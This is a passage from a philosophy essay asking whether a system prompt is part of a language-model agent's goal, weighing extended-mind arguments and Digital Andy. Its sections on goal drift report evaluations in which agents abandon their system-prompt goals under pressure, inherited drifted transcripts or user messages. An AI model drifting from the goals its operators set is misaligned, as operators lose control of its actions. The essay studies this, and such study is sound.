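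Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues on "persona vectors", patterns in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Training data, system prompts and examples in the context window can all strengthen or weaken these patterns. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Lu and colleagues prompted models to play 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost". In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four directions in the space of activations, which has thousands of dimensions, accounted for 70% of the variation between the characters. The other two models in the experiment needed 8 and 19 directions to account for the same share. A prompt that assigns a character seems to move the model to a position in a space that has fairly few dimensions and that training had already formed.

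If the travel company's prompt says "You are a patient, cautious travel agent", the model's understanding of patience and of how a patient agent behaves comes from training. The prompt only selects that trait, which is close to choosing from a menu, so the case for calling the prompt part of the resulting goal is weak.

Other prompts supply something that the weights don't contain. Suppose the company adds a rule that it made up this morning, "Never book flights with these four airlines", followed by their names. Without the prompt, the model could not work out that rule. The rule has the same role as the address in Otto's notebook.

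This makes the prompt a better candidate for a part of the goal, but it doesn't answer the objection. My request for the salt also tells you something you didn't know, and your intention may still be entirely in your head. But you remember my request, while the model's weights retain nothing of the rule about airlines. During the conversation, the rule exists only in the tokens and the activations computed from them.

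Most prompts do some of both. Before the travel company wrote anything, the model already knew what "cheapest" and "noon" meant and was disposed to follow instructions. The company's sentence made those two conditions govern this agent's choices. Training can also lead an agent to do things that the prompt didn't ask for. When the grid-world researchers put a useless key on some maps, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt didn't always suppress the association.

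### Whose goal it is

At one moment, the same weights may be used to find a cheap fare for one customer, find a comfortable one for another, and help a student with an essay. If prompted goals belonged to the bare model, it would be pursuing all of these at once. Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers denies that the model is what we talk to, partly for a similar reason. At most, the bare model has a general disposition to follow instructions, and the prompt is an input to that disposition. So if the host is the bare model, Adams and Aizawa's objection succeeds.

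In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) deny that language models are autonomous agents, partly because the models don't generate their own norms or goals. If that is right, perhaps the goal of finding cheap fares belongs to the travel company. But where a goal comes from doesn't settle whose goal it is, because an employee can take up a goal that her manager gave her.

If the host is the assistant character, there is an argument that the prompt is part of the goal that doesn't start from coupling. Marks and colleagues compare the Assistant to a character in a story, such as David, who wants a job in a story written by a model. When an author writes that David wants the job, the sentence makes it true in the story that he wants it, rather than causing him to want it. If a system prompt did the same for the Assistant, the Assistant's goal would consist at least partly in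 what the prompt states. But an author can't be wrong about what her own character wants unless she contradicts herself, whereas a company can write "Book the cheapest fare" and get an agent that pursues something else. In this respect the prompt resembles a cause, which can occur without its usual effect.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, also separate these characters from fictional ones such as Frodo Baggins. They argue that the user and the model simulate a character together, each modeling the other's mind, so that the character's mind spans the user's brain and the model's computations. On this view, the part of the booking agent's mind outside the model would be in the customer's brain. She has never seen the system prompt and may not know that the agent is looking for cheap fares, so it's hard to see how she could help constitute that goal.

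Marks and colleagues are unsure whether everything that looks like a goal belongs to the Assistant. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a task that the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful one. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before its further training, the same model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds across many versions of the test. So at least one trained preference affects text that isn't the Assistant's own. This makes it harder to attribute the preference to the character alone, but because the preference came from training, we learn little from this test about prompted goals.

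The remaining host is the conversation. Chalmers, in the Simons Foundation abstract, describes the things we talk to as virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads. Beckmann and Butlin explain that on his view the entity can survive a change of model mid-conversation. They disagree, because the new model can't use the old one's keys and values and has to reprocess the text from the beginning. Their example comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found that the word "rabbit" was active in the model before it began the line. If a different model took over after two words, it might well settle on another rhyme.

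That plan was never in the text, so a change of model could destroy it. The system prompt does state the goal of finding a cheap fare, so the new model will receive it. If Chalmers is right that the same entity continues, the tokens carry its goal across the change. But being in the conversation isn't enough to make the prompt part of the conversation's goal, any more than the payment service is part of the booking system's goal.

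### The goal between messages

The strongest case for counting the tokens as part of the goal comes from times when the model is computing nothing for the conversation. Suppose the customer asks for a flight to Lisbon and then goes to lunch. While she is away, the provider may delete the stored keys and values, because it can recompute them from the text. If it does, the only trace of the goal left in her conversation is the text, including the sentence about cheap fares, since the weights are the same ones that serve everybody else.

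If a goal is the state that guides a current action, the agent has no goal during lunch, so the tokens can't be part of one. If a goal is a lasting disposition, we would probably say that the agent still has it, because it would book the €95 flight if the customer came back and said "go ahead". Similarly, Inga still believes that the museum is on 53rd Street when she is asleep.

An internalist usually says that the prompt causes some further state, and that this state is the goal. During lunch the model isn't computing, so there are no activations to be that state, and the disposition depends on the weights and the text. The internalist therefore has to say either that the tokens then partly constitute the goal, or that the agent loses its goal whenever the model stops computing and regains it when the model processes the text again.

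The second answer is not absurd. Keeling and Street discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch's example of a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment, each of whom gets a full transcript of the earlier conversations. Birch thinks the transcript doesn't turn the doctors into one continuing mind. Keeling and Street reply that two running copies of the same model, unlike two doctors, work in exactly the same way. That is a good reply about whether the same character continues, but it doesn't show that the transcript is part of anyone's intention to treat the patient. That intention may not exist between appointments, and each new doctor may form it again by reading the transcript.

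## Clark's reply: incorporation into a system

In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark (2006) argues that stored text can be part of a lasting state of mind even while nobody is reading it, if the text is ready for use in the right way. The transcript would have to be part of such a state between two appointments. The paper replies to Adams and Aizawa and turns around the pencil joke from their chapter, which came out in the same book in 2010.

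### The neuron that doesn't think

Clark asks why the V4 neuron thought that there was a spiral pattern in front of the monkey, and gives the deliberately absurd answer that it was coupled to the monkey. V4 is a visual area of the brain, so a neuron there is clearly part of a cognitive system, but the neuron doesn't think. Clark adds that a whole lobe of the brain doesn't think either. So the fact that a pencil doesn't think doesn't settle whether it is part of something that does.

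The same goes for prompts. It would be silly to say that coupling the sentence about cheap fares to the model makes the sentence want a cheap fare. But no single attention head wants a cheap fare either, and attention heads are certainly parts of the model.

Clark finds it almost unintelligible to call a part of a system "cognitive" or "noncognitive" when it is considered by itself. In *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, Aizawa describes coupling arguments as concluding that outside influences are themselves cognitive processes. Clark says he never drew that conclusion about Otto's notebook. He appeals to coupling to explain how an object that is neither cognitive nor noncognitive in itself becomes a proper part of a cognitive system. He agrees that most couplings don't achieve this, and he doubts that anyone ever thought they did. He asks which kinds of coupling incorporate a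 thing into a cognitive system and which leave it as something the system merely uses. He and Chalmers answered with the conditions they placed on the notebook, such as constant availability and trust.

Adams and Aizawa also take Clark to hold that ordinary tool use regularly extends the mind. He replies that he and Chalmers claimed only that minds would extend in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine and need no great technological advance. So he can concede that using a pencil doesn't extend the mind and still hold that Otto's notebook is part of Otto's mind.

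Clark then argues that coupling matters even if Adams and Aizawa are right that only things of a certain nature can be parts of a mind. A living neuron in a laboratory dish has the right nature, but it isn't part of anybody's mind, though it might become part of one if a surgeon implanted it. Clark can't see what else could determine which mind it belongs to, apart from some kind of coupling at some time in its history. Adams and Aizawa have to accept this point in some form. The travel company's sentence is in a similar position. Identical copies of it may be in a thousand conversations at once, and if a copy is part of one agent's goal and not another's, this must be because that agent's computations draw on it.

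### Poise

Clark therefore needs to say what the right kind of coupling achieves, and his answer is "poise". Inga has a standing belief about the museum, which means that even when she isn't thinking about it the information is on hand to guide what she does, what she says and what else she infers. Clark, in *Supersizing the mind* (2008), holds that coupling matters only indirectly, because it can put stored information into this state of readiness. His argument can be set out as follows:

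1. A state is a standing belief if it has a certain role, which is to keep information ready to guide reasoning and behavior in familiar ways.
2. The entry in Otto's notebook, together with the rest of Otto, has that role.
3. So the entry is part of what Otto's standing belief consists of.

Clark's argument does not assume that whatever is coupled to a mind is part of it. The first premise is a form of functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of what it does, not what it is made of. Clark borrows the term "common-sense functionalism" from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who think that ordinary people know the roles of beliefs and desires well enough to recognize these states. The roles are coarse, so two systems can fill the same role by very different means. Clark applies the premise only to standing states and takes no position on whether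 conscious experience also depends only on roles.

Adams and Aizawa suspected in 2001 that this was behaviorism, because Otto and Inga would share a belief merely by acting alike. Clark answers that poised information also guides inferences that never lead to action. He adds that common-sense functionalists can put some requirements on what happens inside a thinker. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, for example, deny that a creature that got all its actions from a lookup table would be a thinker.

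The best-known support for the second premise is a thought experiment in Clark's *Memento's Revenge* about Martians whose biology lets them store an image of a printed page, call it up later and read it. Clark thinks that we would count the stored images as part of a Martian's memory, even before the Martian had called one up. Yet an image of a page is as passive as a notebook, and it means something only because of the conventions of a written language. So neither passivity nor dependence on convention can disqualify Otto's entry, and Clark thinks the only remaining objection is a prejudice in favor of skin and skull. He points out that some people with exceptional memories recall a passage similarly, by inspecting a mental image of the page.

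An opponent could say that the Martian remembers what the page looked like but doesn't believe what is written on it until he reads it. Terry Dartnall put a similar worry to Clark. If a chip in my head gave me access to a treatise on nuclear physics, I wouldn't know any nuclear physics, and the treatise might even be in a language I can't read. Clark replies that we can learn a Latin text by rote without understanding it, and that this is knowledge of a kind. That reply is weak, since someone who does this knows the words but not what they mean. A better reply is that the treatise isn't poised, because I can't use it to guide anything, whereas Otto can read his notebook and acts on what it says. Dartnall's case therefore fits the first premise rather well.

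The Martian's images sit unread until he needs them, as do the booking agent's tokens while the customer is at lunch. If the images count as part of a standing state before he calls them up, location seems to be the only reason not to count the tokens too.

Poise doesn't exclude everything that Adams and Aizawa would want it to, however. The sentence in the travel company's settings file is also ready to guide bookings in all the conversations that haven't started yet. The file no longer matters to a conversation under way, but if we take the host to be the company's whole booking service, which continues from one customer to the next, the file is to the service roughly what the notebook is to Otto between consultations. The menu setting that produces the sentence may be poised in the same way. Whether a piece of text is poised therefore depends on whose state we are asking about. Clark didn't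 have to address this because Otto is the only host in his example.

### The mark of the cognitive

Adams and Aizawa don't think that readiness for use can settle the matter. They want a mark of the cognitive, a property that sets cognitive processes apart from all others. They propose that a cognitive process must involve underived content and must belong to certain kinds of causal process. They admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive, so they offer these conditions as a hypothesis.

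Derived content is meaning that a thing gets from convention, as a stop sign does. Adams and Aizawa think that thoughts get their meaning in some other way, partly because people can't agree on what a pattern of firing neurons will mean if they have no way to identify the pattern. On their view, a process with no underived content isn't cognitive, and Otto's notebook contains only conventional English. Clark answers that a cognitive process may need some underived content without needing it in every part. When Otto reads his entry, many of his brain states have underived content, and between readings the entry is poised to take part in a process that includes them. This answer seems sufficient, and it also applies to the booking agent's prompt if the model's activations have underived content. Perhaps they do, since engineers can identify and even edit activations but have to discover what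 they represent, for example with probes, and can't settle it by agreement. If activations have only derived content, nothing in the booking agent is cognitive by this test, and the prompt is no less cognitive than the rest.

### A motley of tools

Clark has more trouble with the causal condition. Adams and Aizawa think that a science should group things by the processes that underlie them, and that psychologists have found regularities typical of the processes in brains. People remember the first and last items on a list better than the middle ones, and they remember more if they group items into larger units. Under Weber's law, the smallest change a person can notice is a constant proportion of the original stimulus, so someone who can just feel 2 grams added to 100 will need about 4 grams added to 200. Otto's notebook follows no such laws and, for example, preserves the middle entries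 as well as the first and last.

In their 2010 chapter, Adams and Aizawa also argue that tools such as a piece of string, a rock and a DVD player share no principles of information processing. A science of people together with their tools would have to cover an endless list of such things, because people can make tools out of anything. Adams and Aizawa call this collection a motley. They accept that the brain also contains many kinds of process, such as those for seeing and remembering, but they think the number is limited because an animal's genes and surroundings constrain what its neurons can do.

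Clark objects that the condition is far too specific to humans. He argues that if aliens never recalled the end of a list better than the rest and never mixed things up, we would surely still say that they remembered things. He adds that no one would stop calling a person's recall memory because it was slightly faster than normal or much less prone to loss.

Piredda makes the objection more precise. She argues that because Adams and Aizawa accept that cognition could in principle extend beyond the head, they can't use the peculiarities of human memory as a strict guide to what is cognitive. Her example is Miller's rule, the finding that people can usually hold five to seven letters in short-term memory. Adams and Aizawa deny that short-term memory has to obey this rule, but they still want such findings to guide us in separating cognitive processes from others. Piredda says that this confuses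 the typical with the normative. Psychologists mostly study human beings, so their findings describe human memory. An animal with a different capacity would still have a memory, and she leaves open the possibility that an artificial system could have one too.

This is a fair criticism of the condition as a definition, but Adams and Aizawa could still use the findings as evidence. A difference in how two things work is some reason to think they are different kinds of thing, even if no single difference is decisive.

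Clark also answers the objection that brains and tools are a motley. He thinks it unwise to decide without empirical research that they have no interesting laws in common. Researchers have found mathematical patterns called power laws in both ant colonies and the World Wide Web, and a single account of storing, transforming and retrieving information may cover both Otto's notebook and Inga's memory. Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has pointed to a possibility but has not produced a law. They add that a shared account wouldn't be enough, since physics covers both brains and notebooks, but that doesn't make notebooks cognitive. Their reply seems right.

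Clark's stronger argument is that processes inside the head also differ from one another. Conscious seeing and the unconscious use of vision to guide the hand may work by different computations. Slow, deliberate thinking deteriorates quickly when a person has too much to attend to, while fast, automatic thinking doesn't. Clark cites the philosopher Neil Levy, who concludes from such findings that the mind is made up of at least two natural kinds, if natural kinds are what causal regularities pick out. Clark suspects that processes involving tools differ from inner processes no more than inner processes differ from each other. He compares the study of the mind to the study of home audio, which is a legitimate subject even though it involves many kinds of factor and has no single set of laws. He thinks the various processes of a mind all help control the behavior of a being that reasons and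 feels. Piredda quotes his criterion from the 2010 paper, that a process is cognitive because it "supports intelligent behavior".

Adams and Aizawa reply that even if the processes inside the head are a mixed collection, they may be a different mixed collection from the processes outside it, in which case cognition is still in the head. That follows, but if no common law unites the inner processes, it is no longer clear why a difference in causal processes should put the boundary of the mind at the skull and not somewhere within it. Clark's criterion is too broad to settle what the parts of a process are, because the booking agent's electricity supply also meets it, so Clark has to rely on poise to exclude the electricity.

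### One mechanism for many texts

The motley argument looks much weaker for language models than for people. Otto has to find his notebook, turn the pages and read, and Inga does none of this when she recalls an address. The booking agent uses the same mechanism, self-attention, to draw on the operator's sentence, the customer's messages and the text it has written itself. Adams and Aizawa complained that Clark offered no regularity that covers both sides of the boundary. If the model's own words are on one side and the operator's on the other, the rule for computing attention weights is such a regularity.

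They could answer that all this processing happens in the model, and that processing two things in the same way proves little about the things themselves. A stomach digests an apple from the garden in the same way as an apple from a shop, and neither apple is part of the stomach. The comparison is apt, and it gives a reason to count both the operator's text and the model's own output as parts of the agent's thinking, or to count neither. This makes it hard for someone who already holds that a model's written-out reasoning is part of its thinking to exclude the system prompt on causal grounds, but it puts no pressure on someone who thinks the reasoning is only a record.

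Some of the motley remains, because the airlines' price lists and the payment service work on quite different principles from the model and from each other. But their results arrive in the context window as tokens, which the model then treats like any other text.

Adams and Aizawa can also raise a more basic question, whether the model is a cognitive system at all. They would need a better objection than that it runs on silicon. Clark describes an experiment in which an artificial neuron worked in a group with 14 biological ones from a Californian spiny lobster, and he suspected they would concede that content doesn't require neural tissue. A rejoinder to him, *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, supports his suspicion by treating the idea that many materials could realize a mind as a familiar functionalist view, not the radical claim in dispute.

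So their objection would have to be about how the model works. They made this kind of argument about chess in 2001. Grandmasters seem to consider very few moves, whereas the strongest computers of the time considered millions, and Adams and Aizawa concluded that the two processes were too different to form one cognitive kind. Someone could say the same about a program that, unlike a human reader, weighs every earlier token in thousands of parallel lookups before it produces the next one.

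One piece of their evidence is out of date, though. In the 2010 chapter, Adams and Aizawa list devices that process information differently from the brain, including personal computers, and say this is why the brain can process language and the devices can't. Computers now process language well enough to book flights by conversation. They may still do it differently from brains, but Adams and Aizawa can no longer point to a missing ability as a sign of the difference.

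Smart and colleagues, Clark among them, suggest avoiding the dispute by speaking of computation instead of cognition. The question is then whether a model's computations extend beyond the model. They point out that researchers have also applied the idea of extension to the swimming of bluefin tuna and the digestion of certain insects. The closest case to a prompt is the differentiable neural computer, a neural network coupled to an external memory that it can read and change. It can work out a route on the London Underground by consulting a stored map. Smart and colleagues expect the change of vocabulary to make little difference to the arguments.

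Moving from cognition to computation makes the mark of the cognitive irrelevant, which helps anyone who wants to discuss prompts, but it doesn't help distinguish causes from parts. A payroll program reads the hours that people worked from a file, and it is unclear whether the file is part of the computation or only its input. Clark could settle the case of Otto by appealing to what everyone knows about belief, but ordinary people have no comparable knowledge of what belongs to a computation. The move therefore removes the premise his reply depends on, unless we can substitute another familiar role for that of belief. For prompts, we can use the role of a goal, because a goal in the sense defined earlier can belong to a computational system as well as to a mind.

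### From the system to the goal

Even if Clark is right about incorporation, and the model and its prompt form a single system, Adams and Aizawa's objection to inferences from systems still applies. The payment service, for example, is part of the booking system but not part of the goal. Piredda tries to use their nerve example against them, noting that nerves and muscles are parts of one neuromuscular system even though neither is part of the other. That is true, but the release of the chemical still isn't part of the muscle's contraction, and a goal is more like the contraction than like the whole system.

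Clark's own defense of the notebook leads to the same point. He answers the complaint that the notebook doesn't think by arguing that a whole can have a property its parts lack. If a cognitive system had to be capable of conscious awareness, it would be crazy to demand awareness from each of its parts, and a moral agent can reason about the good of others although no single part of her can. But by the same reasoning, an agent can have a goal that some of its parts have nothing to do with, so incorporation into the agent is not enough to involve a part in the goal.

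Poise is more useful here because it links a particular piece of information to a particular state. Otto's notebook may also have an entry about his dentist, but the entry about 53rd Street is the one that guides him to the museum, so only that entry is a candidate for being part of his belief about the museum. Similarly, the booking agent's system prompt may contain a line about politeness and a line about cheap fares, but only the line about fares is poised to make the agent pass over the flight that lands at 14:30. If Clark's reply helps with prompted goals, it does so through the argument from poise rather than through membership in a system.

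But his argument is about beliefs. Piredda writes that external things can realize "even desires" but doesn't develop the idea. In his foreword to Clark's book, Chalmers says that his phone "harbors my desires", since it holds a memo of his favorite dishes. The memo records preferences he had already formed by eating, whereas the travel company's sentence gives the agent a preference it would otherwise lack.

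The sentence seems to have the role of a goal. Because of it, the agent compares prices, rejects late arrivals and stops once it has booked, and it will do this for any date and any list of flights while the sentence stays in the context window. But the sentence has this effect only because training has disposed the model to follow its operator's instructions. One could therefore say that the agent's goal is to do what the operator wants, and that the agent uses the sentence only to learn what that is.

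The maneuver resembles what Clark calls the "Otto 2-step", the needless extra belief about where the address is written. With prompts, however, the extra step does explain something. A trained disposition to follow the operator explains why the agent takes up the prompt about comfort as readily as the one about price, and why it refuses some instructions that it has been trained to refuse. It also helps explain why the agent doesn't usually adopt every command in its window, such as "Fly business class today!" in an advertisement that a customer has pasted into her message. The sentence about cheap fares would then be closer to a belief, the kind of state Clark's argument was made for, and the goal would be in the weights.

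Someone who thinks the prompt is part of the agent's goal can reply that a goal can serve another goal and still be a goal. An employee who wants to do her job well, and who learns that her job is to find cheap fares, now has the goal of finding cheap fares. We can predict which flight she will book from this specific goal, but not from her general wish to do well. The specific goal plausibly consists of the general wish together with her belief about what the job requires. If so, and if the agent's corresponding belief is partly in its prompt, then the prompt is part of the agent's goal.

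Adams and Aizawa would apply their distinction again here. Your belief that I want the salt may be part of your intention to pass it, or it may only have caused that intention. Clark's account of poise doesn't settle which, because it explains when information counts as believed but not how a belief and a wish make up a goal.

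## Whether a system prompt meets the conditions for incorporation

On Clark's account of poise, stored text can be part of a standing state if it is ready to guide what its owner does, but the account doesn't settle how ready the text has to be. A more specific standard comes from the notebook example. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features that make it reasonable to treat the entries in the notebook as Otto's beliefs:

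1. **Reliably available.** The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. **Easily accessible.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. **Automatically endorsed.** When he finds an entry, he accepts it.
4. **Endorsed in the past.** He consciously accepted the information at some point, and it is in the notebook because he did.

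Clark and Chalmers don't treat the list as a definition. They think that the word "belief" applies less and less clearly as a case loses these features, and that some cases in between may have no definite answer. They wrote the list for people's beliefs, so testing the booking agent's system prompt against it extends it from people to language models and from beliefs to goals. The agent in this test has to be one running conversation, because the bare model serves many conversations at once and none of their prompts is a constant for it.

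### Availability, access and authorship

Clark and Chalmers only require the information to be available in most situations where Otto needs it. They don't think it matters that he showers without his notebook and can't read it in the dark, because Inga doesn't lose her belief when she is asleep or drunk. The booking agent's prompt is available more consistently than the notebook. As long as the conversation fits in the context window, the model compares each new token's query with the keys of the prompt, so it always draws on the prompt at least slightly when it chooses a flight.

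The prompt could become unavailable if the conversation outgrew the window and the software dropped the oldest text. Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, tested this kind of loss in four models of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. They gave each model a task about a trip, with five facts to remember and a window too short to hold the whole exchange. The models recalled none of the five facts unless they had an outside store or an instruction to restate the facts in every reply. The travel company can avoid this by having its software keep the system prompt and drop older messages instead.

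Khan and Lipizzi also express availability and easy access as a time limit. If memory may take up a share β of an agent's time, one step of reasoning takes *r* seconds and one lookup takes *c* seconds, the agent can make at most β/(1 − β) × *r*/*c* lookups per step. With a share of 10% and steps of one second, a store inside the agent's own program, which takes about 0.00012 seconds per lookup, allows roughly 950 lookups per step. An online database that takes 0.312 seconds per lookup allows 0.36, which is less than one.

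In one experiment, the speed of memory lookups affected what an agent did. Before each action, a routine checked a store to see whether the agent had already done the same thing. When lookups were almost instant, the agent repeated none of 12 actions. When they took 110 milliseconds, longer than the fixed time allowed for memory, it repeated 7.2 on average.

A system prompt is already in the context window and needs no separate lookup, so it passes the test of easy access more readily than any database. Clark and Chalmers require less than this. They imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose link to her own memories is slow and inefficient, and say she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information.

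Khan and Lipizzi accept that no measurement of speed, reliability or tightness can show that a store is part of a cognitive process, so they don't claim that speed answers Adams and Aizawa. They claim only that if something is working memory because of its role, as people who build agents usually assume, then a fast enough store has that role. The booking agent's prompt is about as available and accessible as anything could be, but it likewise might only be a cause.

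The prompt fails the condition of past endorsement. Otto wrote down the address because he had accepted it, whereas the travel company wrote the sentence about cheap fares before the conversation began. Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, and mention that it could be dropped.

### Endorsement under pressure

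Endorsement is harder to check. For a belief, it means Otto accepts what he reads. For a goal, the nearest equivalent is that the agent pursues what its prompt states, even when other text in the window conflicts with it. Researchers who study goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, have tested this.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, the agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Its system prompt sets one of two goals, maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and the stocks that serve one goal don't serve the other. The agent then receives messages that favor the other goal, such as complaints from clients or news of rivals who are doing better, but none contains a direct instruction to change goals. The drift score compares each run with a run of the same model without this pressure.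 If the model puts 80% of its budget into stocks that serve its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure, it scores 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each set-up. When the system prompt simply stated a goal, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was to maximize profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to minimize emissions. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9.

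Drift fell significantly in every comparison when the researchers strengthened the prompt to say that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other one. The 240 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift also used this wording. In those runs, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal for up to 64 steps and then return to its original one.

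To find the cause of drift, the researchers also replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt wasn't the main problem. Then they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own messages with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these messages, which suggests that agents tend to continue the pattern of their earlier output. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

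In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation on newer models, mostly from 2025, with a more explicit system prompt. Once the agent has invested its whole budget, their score equals the share of the money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted, while the newer models showed only small fluctuations. They then made the test harder in several ways.

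| What worked against the system prompt | Models that mostly kept to it | Models that often didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that favored the opposite goal | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| The transcript of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash (standard) |
| The model's own 15 steps towards the opposite goal, before the researchers edited the system prompt | GPT and Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) |
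| A user message that stated the opposite goal | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash (both versions), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (standard) |

GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt over the user's message in every run. Among the other models, resisting one kind of pressure didn't guarantee resisting another. Qwen3-235B ranked third, behind the two GPT models, at following the system prompt over the user, but it readily continued another agent's drift. The Gemini models did what the user asked, but they switched to a new goal as soon as the researchers edited the system prompt.

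These tests were narrow. Each was run ten times in the trading simulation, and every model that took over a drifted transcript after pressure alone was given the same transcript. In another simulation, the agent had to order a queue of emergency patients so that those with insurance came first, while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to put the most severely ill first. Of the models that took over from a drifted agent there, only Qwen3-235B still showed much drift. So whether a model endorses its system prompt depends on the model, the wording and the task, and these experiments don't support a general answer for language models.

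### What drift shows about parthood

Suppose a customer complains several times about cramped seats and the booking agent, without being told to, starts choosing the comfortable flight. Then the agent hasn't endorsed the sentence about cheap fares in the way Otto endorses his entries, so by Clark and Chalmers's standard that sentence is less clearly part of its goal. If the agent had abandoned the goal of cheap fares altogether, the sentence couldn't be part of its current goal, though it might have been part of an earlier one.

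Weak adherence to a system prompt wouldn't show that the prompt only caused the model's goal and wasn't part of it. Someone on a diet may give in to cake after three offers, but that doesn't show that her wish to lose weight was outside her head. A goal can have a weak effect on behavior wherever it is located. If the prompt only caused the goal, its effect would also have to weaken for the agent to drift, so drift doesn't favor either view.

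Drift scores are also an imperfect measure of endorsement, because they record what the agent buys. When the thinking versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over a drifted portfolio, they typically seemed to identify the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Otto would still believe the museum was on 53rd Street if he got lost on the way. GPT-5-mini drifted when the system prompt didn't tell it to use its whole budget, including the money already in stocks, and stopped drifting when the researchers added this instruction. It may have accepted the goal all along and misunderstood what the goal required.

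Strong adherence to a prompt is weak evidence of incorporation. GPT-5.1's steady pursuit of profit shows that its prompt dependably influences its purchases, but nerves dependably influence muscles too. Comparing prompted goals with trained goals would be more informative. If trained goals held firm under the same pressure while prompted ones gave way, Adams and Aizawa would have a difference in how the two work, similar to the differences they find between memory and notebooks. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* covers only prompted goals and lists this as a limitation.

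The edited system prompt is the closest of these tests to Clark and Chalmers's own examples. They ask, without settling the question, whether Otto believes a false entry that somebody else has put in his notebook. Here the researchers changed the system prompt, the model's equivalent of the notebook, halfway through. The Gemini and GPT models then pursued the new goal, much as Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the old one. Their goal by then evidently depended more on the record of their earlier actions than on the current system prompt, so the current prompt is a poor candidate for part of that goal. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had missed the change or had set it aside because of the earlier context.

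### Digital Andy

The closest published case to a system prompt is Digital Andy, a chatbot that Smart and colleagues built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy without training the underlying model further. They collected 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, and split the text twice, once by paragraph (7,931 pieces) and once by section (1,086). A separate model turned each piece into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings had similar lists. They stored the pieces and their lists in an online database.

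When a user asks a question, the Digital Andy App turns it into a list of the same kind and finds the pieces with the closest lists, either 20 paragraphs or 5 sections. The App then writes a prompt that contains the question, the pieces and an instruction to use the pieces. It sends this to a version of GPT-3.5, along with a system prompt containing the instruction to impersonate Clark, and shows the user the model's answer. Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation.

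Smart and colleagues put 20 questions to the model in four conditions:

- with retrieved paragraphs;
- with retrieved sections;
- without retrieval, but with the system prompt about impersonating Clark;
- without retrieval, and with the standard system prompt.

They judged the answers in the last condition to be worse than those with retrieval, and they found little difference between paragraphs and sections on these questions. But on an extra question about Clark's cat, Lolo, only the version with paragraphs produced an answer that included the fact that he had a cat. Its best match was a paragraph from one of his books that mentions Lolo, while the list of numbers for a whole section blurs a detail like that.

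### The redundancy problem

The earlier comparison of system prompts showed that the model already had much of Clark's philosophy in its weights. Otto, by contrast, needs his notebook because the address isn't in his memory. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem. If the model's weights already contain the information in the database, the database may not play the role that the notebook plays for Otto.

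They answer with a case in which Inga remembers the address but looks it up in a notebook anyway and acts on what she reads. The entry then guides her just as Otto's guides him, and it seems arbitrary to treat the two differently because she had another way of finding the address. Likewise, someone who works out 777 × 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have multiplied the numbers in her head. So an internal copy doesn't stop an external one from being part of the process on a given occasion.

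This answer works only if the person, or the model, uses the outside copy. If Inga reads her entry, disregards it and relies on her memory, the entry plays no part in her belief. Smart and colleagues therefore look for signs that GPT-3.5 used the retrieved passages. Its answers occasionally referred to the retrieved information despite an instruction in the prompt not to mention it. Its answers also differed with and without retrieval. When asked about the Dark Room Problem, a puzzle for Clark's theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input, the model connected the puzzle to the theory only when it had retrieved sections. Smart and colleagues add that the problem came from their choice of a famous philosopher and wouldn't arise with a store of unpublished work.

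This shows that the passages affected the answers, but a mere input would have done that too. Smart and colleagues also asked Digital Andy the question about redundant stores, and its answer identified no difficulty. They admit that it draws on the same literature as they do, so its answer adds little.

The booking agent's prompt is partly redundant in the same sense. A model trained on many conversations about travel may favour cheap flights anyway, and if the company deleted the sentence about them, some bookings would stay the same. Judging by the case of Inga and her notebook, this doesn't disqualify the prompt as long as the model draws on it. The rule about the four airlines isn't redundant.

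### The agency problem

Smart and colleagues take the other difference between Otto and Digital Andy more seriously. Otto looks things up himself because he wants to go to the museum. The App searches the database, inserts the passages and calls GPT-3.5, which only processes the text it is given. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem.

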